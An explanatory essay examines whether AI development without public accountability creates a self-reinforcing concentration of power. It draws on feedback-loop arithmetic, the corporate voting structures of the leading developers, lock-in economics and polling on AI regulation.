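# How AI development without public accountability can concentrate power beyond democratic control

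## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of the day. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards, and who may use the result. Government officials take part in some of these decisions, but legislatures and voters have had a much smaller role.

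Critics argue that AI development without public accountability concentrates power, leaving a growing share of economic or political decisions to fewer people or organisations. They add that this concentration weakens the public bodies that ought to constrain it, which makes further concentration easier. They are describing a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. Some feedback loops keep growing and others die out quickly, so how concentrated power becomes depends largely on which kind this is.

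On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but in substance the companies police themselves. In an opinion piece two weeks later, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objected that a handful of executives and officials were settling such matters in private, without a decision by legislators or a vote by the public. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. One could reply that Americans elected the president who convened the companies,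 so the public did have a say, though very indirectly.

### Power, accountability and democratic input

Many discussions of power start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, reviews what later writers added. They argued that people can also exercise power by keeping a question off the agenda, or by shaping what others want until they accept a decision as natural.

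Economic power is the ability to do these things through control of what others need, such as money, jobs, technology or supplies. Political power is the ability to shape the rules that bind everyone and their enforcement. The economist Zingales (2017) observes in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* that political power comes from broad consent, made formal by elections, in a democracy, and from control of the army and the police in most autocracies. Officials have political power from their office. A company has some too when its wishes change what a law says or whether anyone enforces it. The two kinds of power often go together, but a small agency with the right statute can stop a very rich company. Kim and colleagues count reducing power to resources such as money among the common mistakes in measuring it.

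Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. This follows the definition that *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposed for the study of European government. Bovens calls the two sides the actor and the forum. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face formal consequences, like a fine, or informal ones, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not use these consequences, but they have to be possible. A minister who must answer to a parliament that can force a resignation is accountable in this sense. A company that publishes a safety report addressed to nobody in particular is only transparent, since no specific forum examines it.

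Democratic input comes earlier. Accountability looks back at a decision; input goes into the decision before anyone takes it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, grade it by how much authority the usual decision-maker gives up. Suppose a company needs rules on how far its AI system may try to persuade people:

- At level 0 the company writes the rules alone.
- At level 1 a public process, typically a representative group of citizens, makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes.
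- At level 2 the process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance.
- At level 3 the company loses the veto.
- At level 4 the company commits itself beforehand to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition arises.
- At level 5 the public process also governs when and how such processes take place.

On this scale, the phrase "without the public" needs some qualification, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all experimented with public processes. In Anthropic's, called Collective Constitutional AI, a roughly representative sample of the US public proposed and evaluated principles for an AI system to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on a lightly edited version of those principles, and later used one of the clauses in training a model it released. The exercise informed the company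 but did not bind it, and it concerned how a model should behave, a narrower question than whether to build a more capable one.

Bovens counts obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, so the outside evaluators in the White House pact provide some accountability. But no public body can penalize a company for breaking a promise that is only morally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up an industry-funded body to coordinate testing and incident reports, modeled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a federal agency supervises the brokers' body, but none supervises the AI companies' body. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), however, can impose real consequences, and weeks before the pact was signed it had opened an inquiry into harm to consumers that covers several of the signatories. The argument's starting premise therefore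 holds in a weaker form than its slogans suggest. There is some accountability for some harms, but the public has little input into the largest decisions.

### The loop, step by step

The argument runs through four stages, and the last feeds the first.

1. Executives and a few officials decide how to develop AI, with little democratic input and weak accountability.
2. Profits and technical capability collect in the leading companies.
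3. Those companies gain money, a position that governments cannot easily do without, and knowledge that outsiders lack.
4. Legislatures, regulators and courts constrain them less, and the next decisions are freer still.

Each arrow between these stages is a causal claim that could be false. Free decisions lead to concentration only if the people making them have reason to push in that direction. Austin thinks they do, because money and politics both reward speed. Speed requires a great deal of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models), which few companies can afford. Basu reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those figures reflect what investors expect, and competition could still take the profits away.

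Concentration must then turn into influence, which can happen in more than one way. A company can spend money on campaigns and lobbyists. Even without lobbying, a government that runs its services on the company's models, or counts on its investment for growth, has its own reasons to avoid a dispute. The company may also keep knowledge of its systems private, and a regulator cannot easily write a rule about a capability it has never seen. The company's influence must still change what public bodies do, and rival lobbies, voters, judges and officials with coercive powers of their own can resist it.

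In the closing step, weaker constraint strengthens the loop only if it changes what companies do next. A developer that would have made the same choice under strict rules gains no meaningful new freedom from lax ones.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a related feedback loop between inequality and weakening democracy. Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool against the inequality that AI could bring.

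### Zingales's vicious circle

People worried about this sort of loop long before AI. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote that the modern corporation had concentrated enough economic power to "compete on equal terms with the modern state". In a 2017 essay, Zingales gave the loop the name that many people now use, the "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power, which then makes more money.

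The name comes from the Medici, the family that dominated Florence. In several medieval Italian cities, rich families took over self-governing communes and ran them largely for their own commercial interests. Zingales blames the circle for Florence's decline from one of Europe's most industrialised cities to a marginal province of a foreign empire. The story is often told with the motto "Money to get power. Power to protect money", but Zingales notes that the recent books attributing it to the Medici give no original source.

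Zingales argues that a firm with market power, meaning one that faces little effective competition, has both a greater ability to influence politics and a greater need to do so. Outright bribes are illegal and fairly rare, so much influence works through implied promises, such as a job after public service. These promises are worth more from a firm that will clearly still exist in ten years. Zingales writes that at the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup meant little, while JP Morgan looked likely to survive. A firm with market power also needs influence more because it has more to lose if a government turns against it. Political success then helps the firm block competitors, which increases its market power again.

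The English East India Company is his most striking case. In 1600 it received a fifteen-year trading monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly, supposedly for a few years. Through further lobbying and bribes, the company kept its monopoly on most goods until 1813 and on tea until 1833.

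Zingales argues from cases, and he chose several of them because they showed wealth and political power reinforcing each other, so they are weak evidence for a general law. He also reports that Google spent only $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02% of its $80 billion revenue. He answers that corporate power should be judged by its results rather than by spending, since a firm that gets its way easily need not spend much. That may be right, but it means that low spending cannot count against the theory. The theory has to be tested by looking for laws and enforcement decisions that would have gone differently without the firm.

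He does not think the circle is inevitable. Whether it forms depends on conditions outside the market: where political power comes from, how free the media are from state and corporate pressure, how independent prosecutors and judges are, who pays for election campaigns, and what people believe about business. He also wants firms to have some political voice, because a state that is too powerful relative to its firms can seize what they own. His ideal is a balance between the two, and he thought the United States had maintained that balance fairly well by historical standards.

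### What may be different about AI

Earlier technologies also shifted power. The printing press moved some of it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved some from landowners to industrialists. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives both examples and then gives reasons why AI might shift more power than they did.

AI could concentrate power more than earlier technologies did, partly because it could take over many kinds of work at once. A water mill replaced only the people who ground grain by hand. If AI replaced workers across many trades, more of what the economy earns would go to the owners of capital and less to workers. AI could also free leaders from needing large numbers of people for large undertakings, as they always have. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million.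 Leaders have to convince these workers that the project is at least tolerable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce.

AI developers can also use their best models inside the company, often before or without any public release, a practice known as internal deployment. Finally, a model can help to build its successor. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading company may pull further ahead, and its rivals could find it hard to catch up.

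Some of these reasons are better established than others. Companies already deploy AI internally, and AI already helps with AI research, though how far that help can go is disputed. An economy that needs few workers and a huge project with almost no staff are still forecasts. 80,000 Hours also lists developments that would spread power instead. Progress may come to depend less on enormous training runs and more on extra computation while a model is answering, which more companies could afford. The speed-up in research may fade and let laggards catch up, and stiff commercial competition may make very capable models available to everyone.

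Dependence and secrecy are not new either. Zingales remarks that a town's main employer has political influence there even if it sells into a competitive market. He also cites work on DuPont, which contaminated a water supply and delayed liability for it by more than thirty years, partly by hiding information and invoking trade-secret law. AI may put a whole national government, rather than a town, in this position.

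### Loop gain

How much any of this matters depends on the loop's strength. Loop gain is the size of the push that returns after one trip round the loop, relative to the push that began it. Imagine that some event, say the repeal of a safety rule, gives developers one extra unit of freedom from public constraint. They grow a little richer and more influential as a result, and after one trip round they have gained a further 0.6 of a unit. The gain is then 0.6. The next trip returns 0.6 of that, or 0.36, and the one after it 0.216. For any constant gain *g* between 0 and 1 the whole series has a finite sum:

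1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.6, this comes to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the loop makes the original push two and a half times as large before levelling off. With *g* = 1.1, each return is bigger than the one before, and the series has no finite sum.

| | Gain 0.6 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First push | 1 | 1 |
| First return | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Second return | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| Tenth return | 0.006 | 2.6 |
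| Total up to the tenth return | 2.5 | 18.5 |

Growth at a gain of 1.1 continues until something lowers the gain, such as a shortage of electricity, a new competitor or a hostile legislature. Some models of politics instead have two stable outcomes, and only a large enough shock moves a society from one to the other.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the gain of the political loop. Even a loop with a gain below 1 can do harm, since it can more than double the effect of a bad decision. The harm is easier to interrupt when the loop is slow. If each trip around it takes a four-year election cycle, ten trips take forty years, which leaves far more opportunity to intervene than if each trip takes six months.

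The loop's gain is also the product of the strengths of its links. If the four links have the made-up strengths 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a push of 1 returns as 0.576, and the effect dies out as the loop repeats. Doubling the weakest link to 0.8 raises the return to 1.152, so the effect grows instead. If any link is zero, nothing returns. Money, dependence and private knowledge are parallel routes, so their effects add up, and a law that closes one leaves the others open.

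In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this mathematics to one part of the argument, the feedback through which AI speeds up AI research. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power. This threshold is related to the loop gain described above but differs because it concerns growth rates. Below 1, AI still improves, but at a declining percentage rate.

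In their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-unit rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since AI coding agents arrived, and is rising. On that estimate, the research loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, but it was getting stronger. They treat the number with caution and publish a list of the data they would need to improve it, including how quickly companies' algorithms improve and how much of the advance comes from AI. The companies hold most of this information internally.

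The political loop is even harder to estimate than the technical loop, which has measurable parts and still gives an uncertain answer. A credible estimate would require measuring every link: how much weak oversight raises the leaders' share of profits and capability, how much a larger share raises their influence, how much influence changes laws and enforcement, and how much those changes alter what the companies do next. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that there was no aggregate index of power over AI, the quantity that is supposed to be growing.

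### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who make the argument often run three statements together:

- Power over AI is concentrating.
- The concentration feeds itself.
- It is moving beyond democratic reach.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Blockbuster built a network of video rental shops that few rivals could match, and then the internet made the shops irrelevant. It had market power, but in Zingales's account politics played no part. In late nineteenth-century American industry, business wealth and political influence did reinforce each other, but corporations did not permanently escape democratic control. Congress barred them from contributing directly to federal candidates in 1907 and strengthened antitrust law in 1914, and the New Deal went further.

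The statements also require different evidence. A claim of concentration requires data on shares over time. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Those shares are high, but figures for a single date cannot show whether they are growing. A claim of self-reinforcement requires evidence for each causal link, because companies can also grow every year simply by selling something people want.

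Loss of democratic reach is the most demanding of the three. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when a few actors acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment here means that power stays concentrated after the original cause has gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI might lead to catastrophe, similarly holds that concentration does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

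State control of AI companies is also different from democratic control. In September 2026 Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. A government that can credibly make such a threat still has control over its companies. But in one of the polls that Austin cites, 63% of Americans wanted a pause so that safeguards could catch up, and Trump's threat pushed the companies in the opposite direction.

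## Who decides how AI is built, and how their choices become fixed

Apart from threats like Trump's, the power to decide how AI is built lies mostly inside the companies. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them. Whoever holds most of the votes can therefore overrule the chief executive, though it may take time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all depart from this pattern in some way.

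### Who can overrule the chief executive

Google, Meta and xAI concentrate votes through dual-class shares. Under this arrangement, founders and insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share, while everyone else gets one (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the founder owns 10 shares with 10 votes each, and the public owns the other 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, while owning 10% of the company.

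Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds over 50% of the company's votes with less than 15% of its stock, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). He could therefore vote out any director who tried to dismiss him. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years, so the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has two people above him.

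Elon Musk has the tightest control over an AI company. xAI has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026, and the terms that SpaceX filed in May for its stock market listing gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors, a body of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to another clause, which would let holders of the high-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors by themselves for as long as a single such share existed (CII, 2026). Only those holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he can't be removed without his own agreement, as Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows* reports.

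Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but those shares control very little. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that the founders' share is enough to decide the other three. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters. Suppliers, including Google, have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, though Zinner cautions that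 these rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to press the company.

On paper, the four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but in practice the check is weaker. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops, one of the trust's four seats was empty shortly before the share sale and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trust therefore had no working majority at that point. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so they act mainly by choosing directors. Anthropic has also kept some of the trust's rules private, which Bilanz criticised just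 before the filing in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

The founders' majority can end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most founders cannot agree on a vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders, and that their voting share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, ordinary shareholders would not gain control quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

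On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The directors had a clear legal right to fire him, but it was of little use once most of the staff threatened to leave.

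OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. These powers appear in a memorandum with California's attorney general, an elected official. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, so he is less exposed to this conflict.

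In Bovens's terms, the trust and the foundation are forums that can impose a serious consequence, but neither is a public forum. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic says on its website that it created the trust because its legal status as a public benefit corporation did not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". A trust can provide the missing supervision without giving anyone outside the company a vote. It also depends heavily on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the selection of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

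### What the companies decide

A developer's leaders decide which work to automate. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is to automate AI research. That choice could affect the pace of the whole field, and no legislature took part in it.

They also decide when a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides, though the safety committee can intervene. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear. Frazier said he had found no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board.

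Executives and staff also decide which values to train into a model, including which requests it refuses, whose instructions take priority, and how it handles disputed questions. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Apart from a few experiments with public input, the companies write these documents themselves. Explaining why OpenAI's guardrails differ from Anthropic's, Altman said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replied that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. His objection was to who decides. Many people might agree with the choice itself, since a model that refused every risky request would be nearly useless.

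Finally, a company decides which models to keep for internal use, and for how long. Customers have no influence over these models, since they cannot put pressure on the company by refusing to buy them.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that inventors and investors choose among many possible paths for technology, rather than following a single natural one. Their own vision of progress and the prospect of profit guide these choices, and the results depend on who has the power to choose. A machine can replace workers or give them new and more valuable things to do. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output grew while most workers' wages barely rose. Workers shared widely in the gains only later, when new industries needed more of them and they had won unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson believe that today's AI companies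 focus too much on replacing people.

This argument has two weak points when applied to a single developer. First, a general-purpose model can both assist a programmer and replace one, so much of the choice falls to thousands of employers. Second, competition limits what a company can do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate AI research, and it will not slow down on its own. If every developer reasons this way, replacing one chief executive changes little, however good the trust or the board. The direction of AI can still be changed, but mainly by a body that can bind all the developers at once, such as a legislature, rather than by one company's trustees.

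### How an early choice becomes hard to undo

Suppose a developer decides to build AI agents that do whole jobs, rather than tools for the people who do those jobs now. In the first month, it could reverse the decision with a memo. Several things then make the decision harder to reverse.

Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder for the company to slow down. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's S-1 disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it. If its board decided to slow down, the company would still owe the payments unless its suppliers released it from the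 contracts, and it would lose some of the revenue meant to cover them. The contracts commit Anthropic more firmly to a scale of business than to a particular model design, because a data centre can run a cautious model as easily as a reckless one.

Customers such as hospitals and banks then build on the product by rewriting their software around the agents, retraining their staff and signing their own contracts. Withdrawing the agents would now disrupt organisations that had no part in the original decision, which gives those organisations good reason to lobby against it.

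In 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. A shared standard makes it easier for customers to switch developers, but it also makes agents that act through outside tools the normal way to use AI, because everyone's tools now work with them.

Habit comes last and is probably the slowest to reverse. Firms stop training beginners in work that agents do, experienced staff retire, and after some years few people remember how to do the job without the agents. By then it may seem strange to ask whether such agents should be built, even though someone once decided to build them.

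### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that small early events can determine which technology wins. His model requires increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

In a simple version, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, half of the customers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preferences. Each existing user of a technology adds 0.5 to its value, and the two kinds of customer arrive in random order.

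At first, all customers pick their favourite. But suppose luck brings A to a lead of five users. If B has *n* users, then A has *n* + 5, and the next customer who prefers B compares:

- B: 10 + 0.5*n*
- A: 8 + 0.5(*n* + 5) = 10.5 + 0.5*n*

A is now worth more than B even to someone who likes B. So that customer picks A too, the lead grows, and everyone afterwards does the same. Economists call this lock-in. On average, one technology or the other locks in after only 25 customers.

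| A's lead in users | Chance that A wins for good | Payment that would win back one B-lover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 60% | none |
| 3 | 80% | none |
| 5 | 100% | just over 0.5 |
| 25 | 100% | just over 10.5 |
| 105 | 100% | just over 50.5 |

If the first customer chooses A, A's chances rise from 50% to 60%. Soon after lock-in, a payment of a little over 0.5 would bring back a customer who prefers B. By the time A leads by 105 users, the payment needed per person is about a hundred times as large.

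In this example A and B are equally good, so it doesn't much matter which one wins. Arthur showed that the worse technology can also win. Suppose A gives its users a benefit of 10 at first and 1 more after each round of use, while B starts at only 4 but would improve by 3 a round. Nobody chooses B at the start, so B never improves. After ten rounds A's benefit is 20, while B's would have been 34 if people had used it instead. If AI that works alongside people needs more years of development than AI that replaces them, it could lose in the same way, although nobody has shown that it does.

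Other economists doubt that this happens often. The standard example of bad lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat a faster layout by coming first. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence that the rival layout was faster and found it weak. They also argued that when a much better technology exists, somebody can profit by paying early users to switch. That remedy works less well when the harm falls on outsiders, because investors don't profit from removing it. The lock-in argument also applies to some parts of AI more than others. A customer can often replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon, so returns to any single model may be modest. Returns are likely to be larger for a general approach, such as agents, in which many companies' investments and tools support each other.

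### Winner on the politics of design

Lock-in matters more to democracy if the technology also settles who has power over whom. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technologies often do this. He compared major innovations to laws, since both set up a framework that people live within for generations, and he thought people are freest to choose when a technology first appears.

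Winner's best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, New York. According to a biography of Robert Moses, the planner had them built too low for buses to keep poor and Black people away from his beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, partly because the law already barred buses from those roads. Winner's example of the tomato harvester is stronger. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the end of the 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The researchers, the university and the large growers each did what made sense to them, and together they changed who held power in a rural economy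 without a vote.

Winner also made a bolder claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of political order. His example was the atom bomb, which requires a strict chain of command. But the tight control that a few companies have over their best AI models is at least partly a decision, as the harvester was. Training a frontier model takes an enormous, centrally managed collection of chips, but once training is over, the developer can keep the model on its own servers or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Either choice might be wise, depending on how dangerous the model is.

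### What the public says it wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that they would decide differently. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause. As Austin describes it, the pause would cover data center construction as well as AI development, and would allow time for safeguards. Someone could therefore support it only because they dislike a nearby data center, and the mention of safeguards makes it more appealing. The wording probably changed a few answers, since the pause was more popular than regulation even though a lasting pause would presumably require some regulation.

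The 86% support for independent safety standards comes from a Quinnipiac poll question in which the only downside was slower development. Support might be lower if the downsides included higher prices or the loss of a tool that people use at work.

The trend over time is more reliable than any one of these numbers. *Democracy should have the keys* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9% over the same period, and the remaining 39% in 2026 felt both equally or gave no answer. Kornbluh, a former White House technology official who wants stronger rules, also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from autumn 2026 in which 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter federal regulation.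 An AP-NORC survey that October found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. These results suggest little enthusiasm for the present course, but they give legislators little guidance on which rules to write.

### Has the public already chosen?

A serious objection to all this is that the public has already accepted the current approach, and critics simply dislike the result. More than a billion people use AI, most of them by choice, and what they do may be better evidence of what they want than what they tell pollsters. Voters also elected the governments that decided to regulate lightly.

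Buying an AI product does not show that the customer approves of how it is built. A person may pay for an AI model to get help with a report, but the same payment also supports the company's next training run, its internal research and its lobbying, and the customer cannot buy the help without supporting the rest. Giving up the product would change little, because one user in a billion has no noticeable effect on what a developer builds. So a person can use AI every day and still want stricter rules for it, just as most drivers want speed limits. Customers' influence in a market also depends on how much they spend, so a large corporate customer has as much influence as thousands of individuals.

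Non-users don't get even this much of a say. AI can affect people who have never opened a chatbot, such as a translator who loses clients, a family that lives beside a new data center, or a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack. Use is still good evidence that people find the products valuable, and any rule that took those products away would have to be justified to the people who use them.

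The point about elected governments is stronger. A decision to leave an industry mostly alone, or to settle for a voluntary pact as the White House did in September 2026, can be democratic even if it is unwise. However, voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, so a winner's position on AI may not be the reason for the win. Elections do give voters a chance to reverse the decision, and some newly elected politicians want to. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, has called for an AI regulator modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But if Arthur's model is even roughly right, a legislature that acts after several years of investment, integration and habit has to impose much higher costs on many more people to get the same result as one that acts at the start, even though its legal powers are the same.

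## How a lead in AI becomes market power, and what erodes it

The leading AI companies keep growing while a legislature waits, and being ahead may make it easier to stay ahead. A lasting lead can become market power, which Zingales argues gives a company more reason and more ability to influence politics. The feedback loop between market power and political influence therefore depends largely on how long leads in AI last.

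### Large fixed costs and many users

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each question it answers adds a small running cost. A developer with many users can therefore spread the training cost over more people and spend the savings on chips and researchers for the next model. If that model is better, it attracts more users, and the cycle repeats.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give rough figures for OpenAI, though they think the cycle is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had over 900 million users in early 2026. They suggest serving those users costs on the order of $5 billion, and cite speculation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost about $1 billion to train. If we assume these are one year's costs, we can compare a company of that size with one that has 1% as many users.

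| Developer | Users | Training cost | Training cost per user | Running cost per user | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 million | $1 billion | $1.11 | $5.56 | $6.67 |
| Small, equally good model | 9 million | $1 billion | $111.11 | $5.56 | $116.67 |
| Small, slightly weaker model | 9 million | $50 million | $5.56 | $5.56 | $11.11 |

A small developer that matches the best model pays 17.5 times as much per user as the large one. If it accepts a slightly weaker model and spends a twentieth as much on training, it pays less than twice as much per user. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, was better than OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and cost just over $5 million to train, roughly a twentieth as much.

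Size also helps less as a company grows. If the large developer doubled its users to 1.8 billion, it would save only another 56 cents per user.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. On the figures above, one company could serve all 900 million users for $6 billion a year, while four companies that each trained their own model would spend $9 billion in total. That fits the definition, but Goldstein and Salib argue that what matters is how large the fixed cost is compared with demand. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. After $5 billion of running costs, it would have $8 billion left, enough for eight such training runs if prices didn't fall.

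Prices would probably fall with eight competitors, and a training run is only part of the fixed cost. Developers also pay for researchers, experiments and models that fail. If those expenses brought each company's fixed costs to $4 billion a year, the same $8 billion would support only two companies. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose a lot of money, which they attribute to investment in research and growth. But if a company has to keep investing like this just to stay at the frontier, the investment is a fixed cost, and the market can support fewer companies than their figures suggest.

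### Revenue, investment and the order of the leaders

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. More revenue lets the companies buy more compute, which keeps the cycle going.

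Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, because Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another earns $5 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

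These growth rates don't fit the simplest version of the cycle, in which OpenAI should have gained the most because it had more revenue to reinvest. Goldstein and Salib cite a report from March 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion and that Anthropic was closing the gap. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that February, and by September it was aiming for a higher valuation than OpenAI's.

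The two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, swapped places while both became much richer. In February 2026 alone, Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI $110 billion. Sums like these protect both companies from newcomers, whichever is ahead.

### Who owns and supplies whom

Much of the investment has come from companies that sell chips and computing power to the developers. KubeDojo's *Chapter 67*, part of an online history of AI, dates some of these ties. Anthropic chose Google as its cloud provider in February 2023, then made Amazon its primary cloud provider that September, when Amazon invested in it. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion and became Anthropic's main training partner, with the training done on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft had already made a similar arrangement with OpenAI, combining cloud capacity with rights to OpenAI's technology. Amazon and Nvidia later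 invested in OpenAI's $110 billion round, so Amazon has backed both developers.

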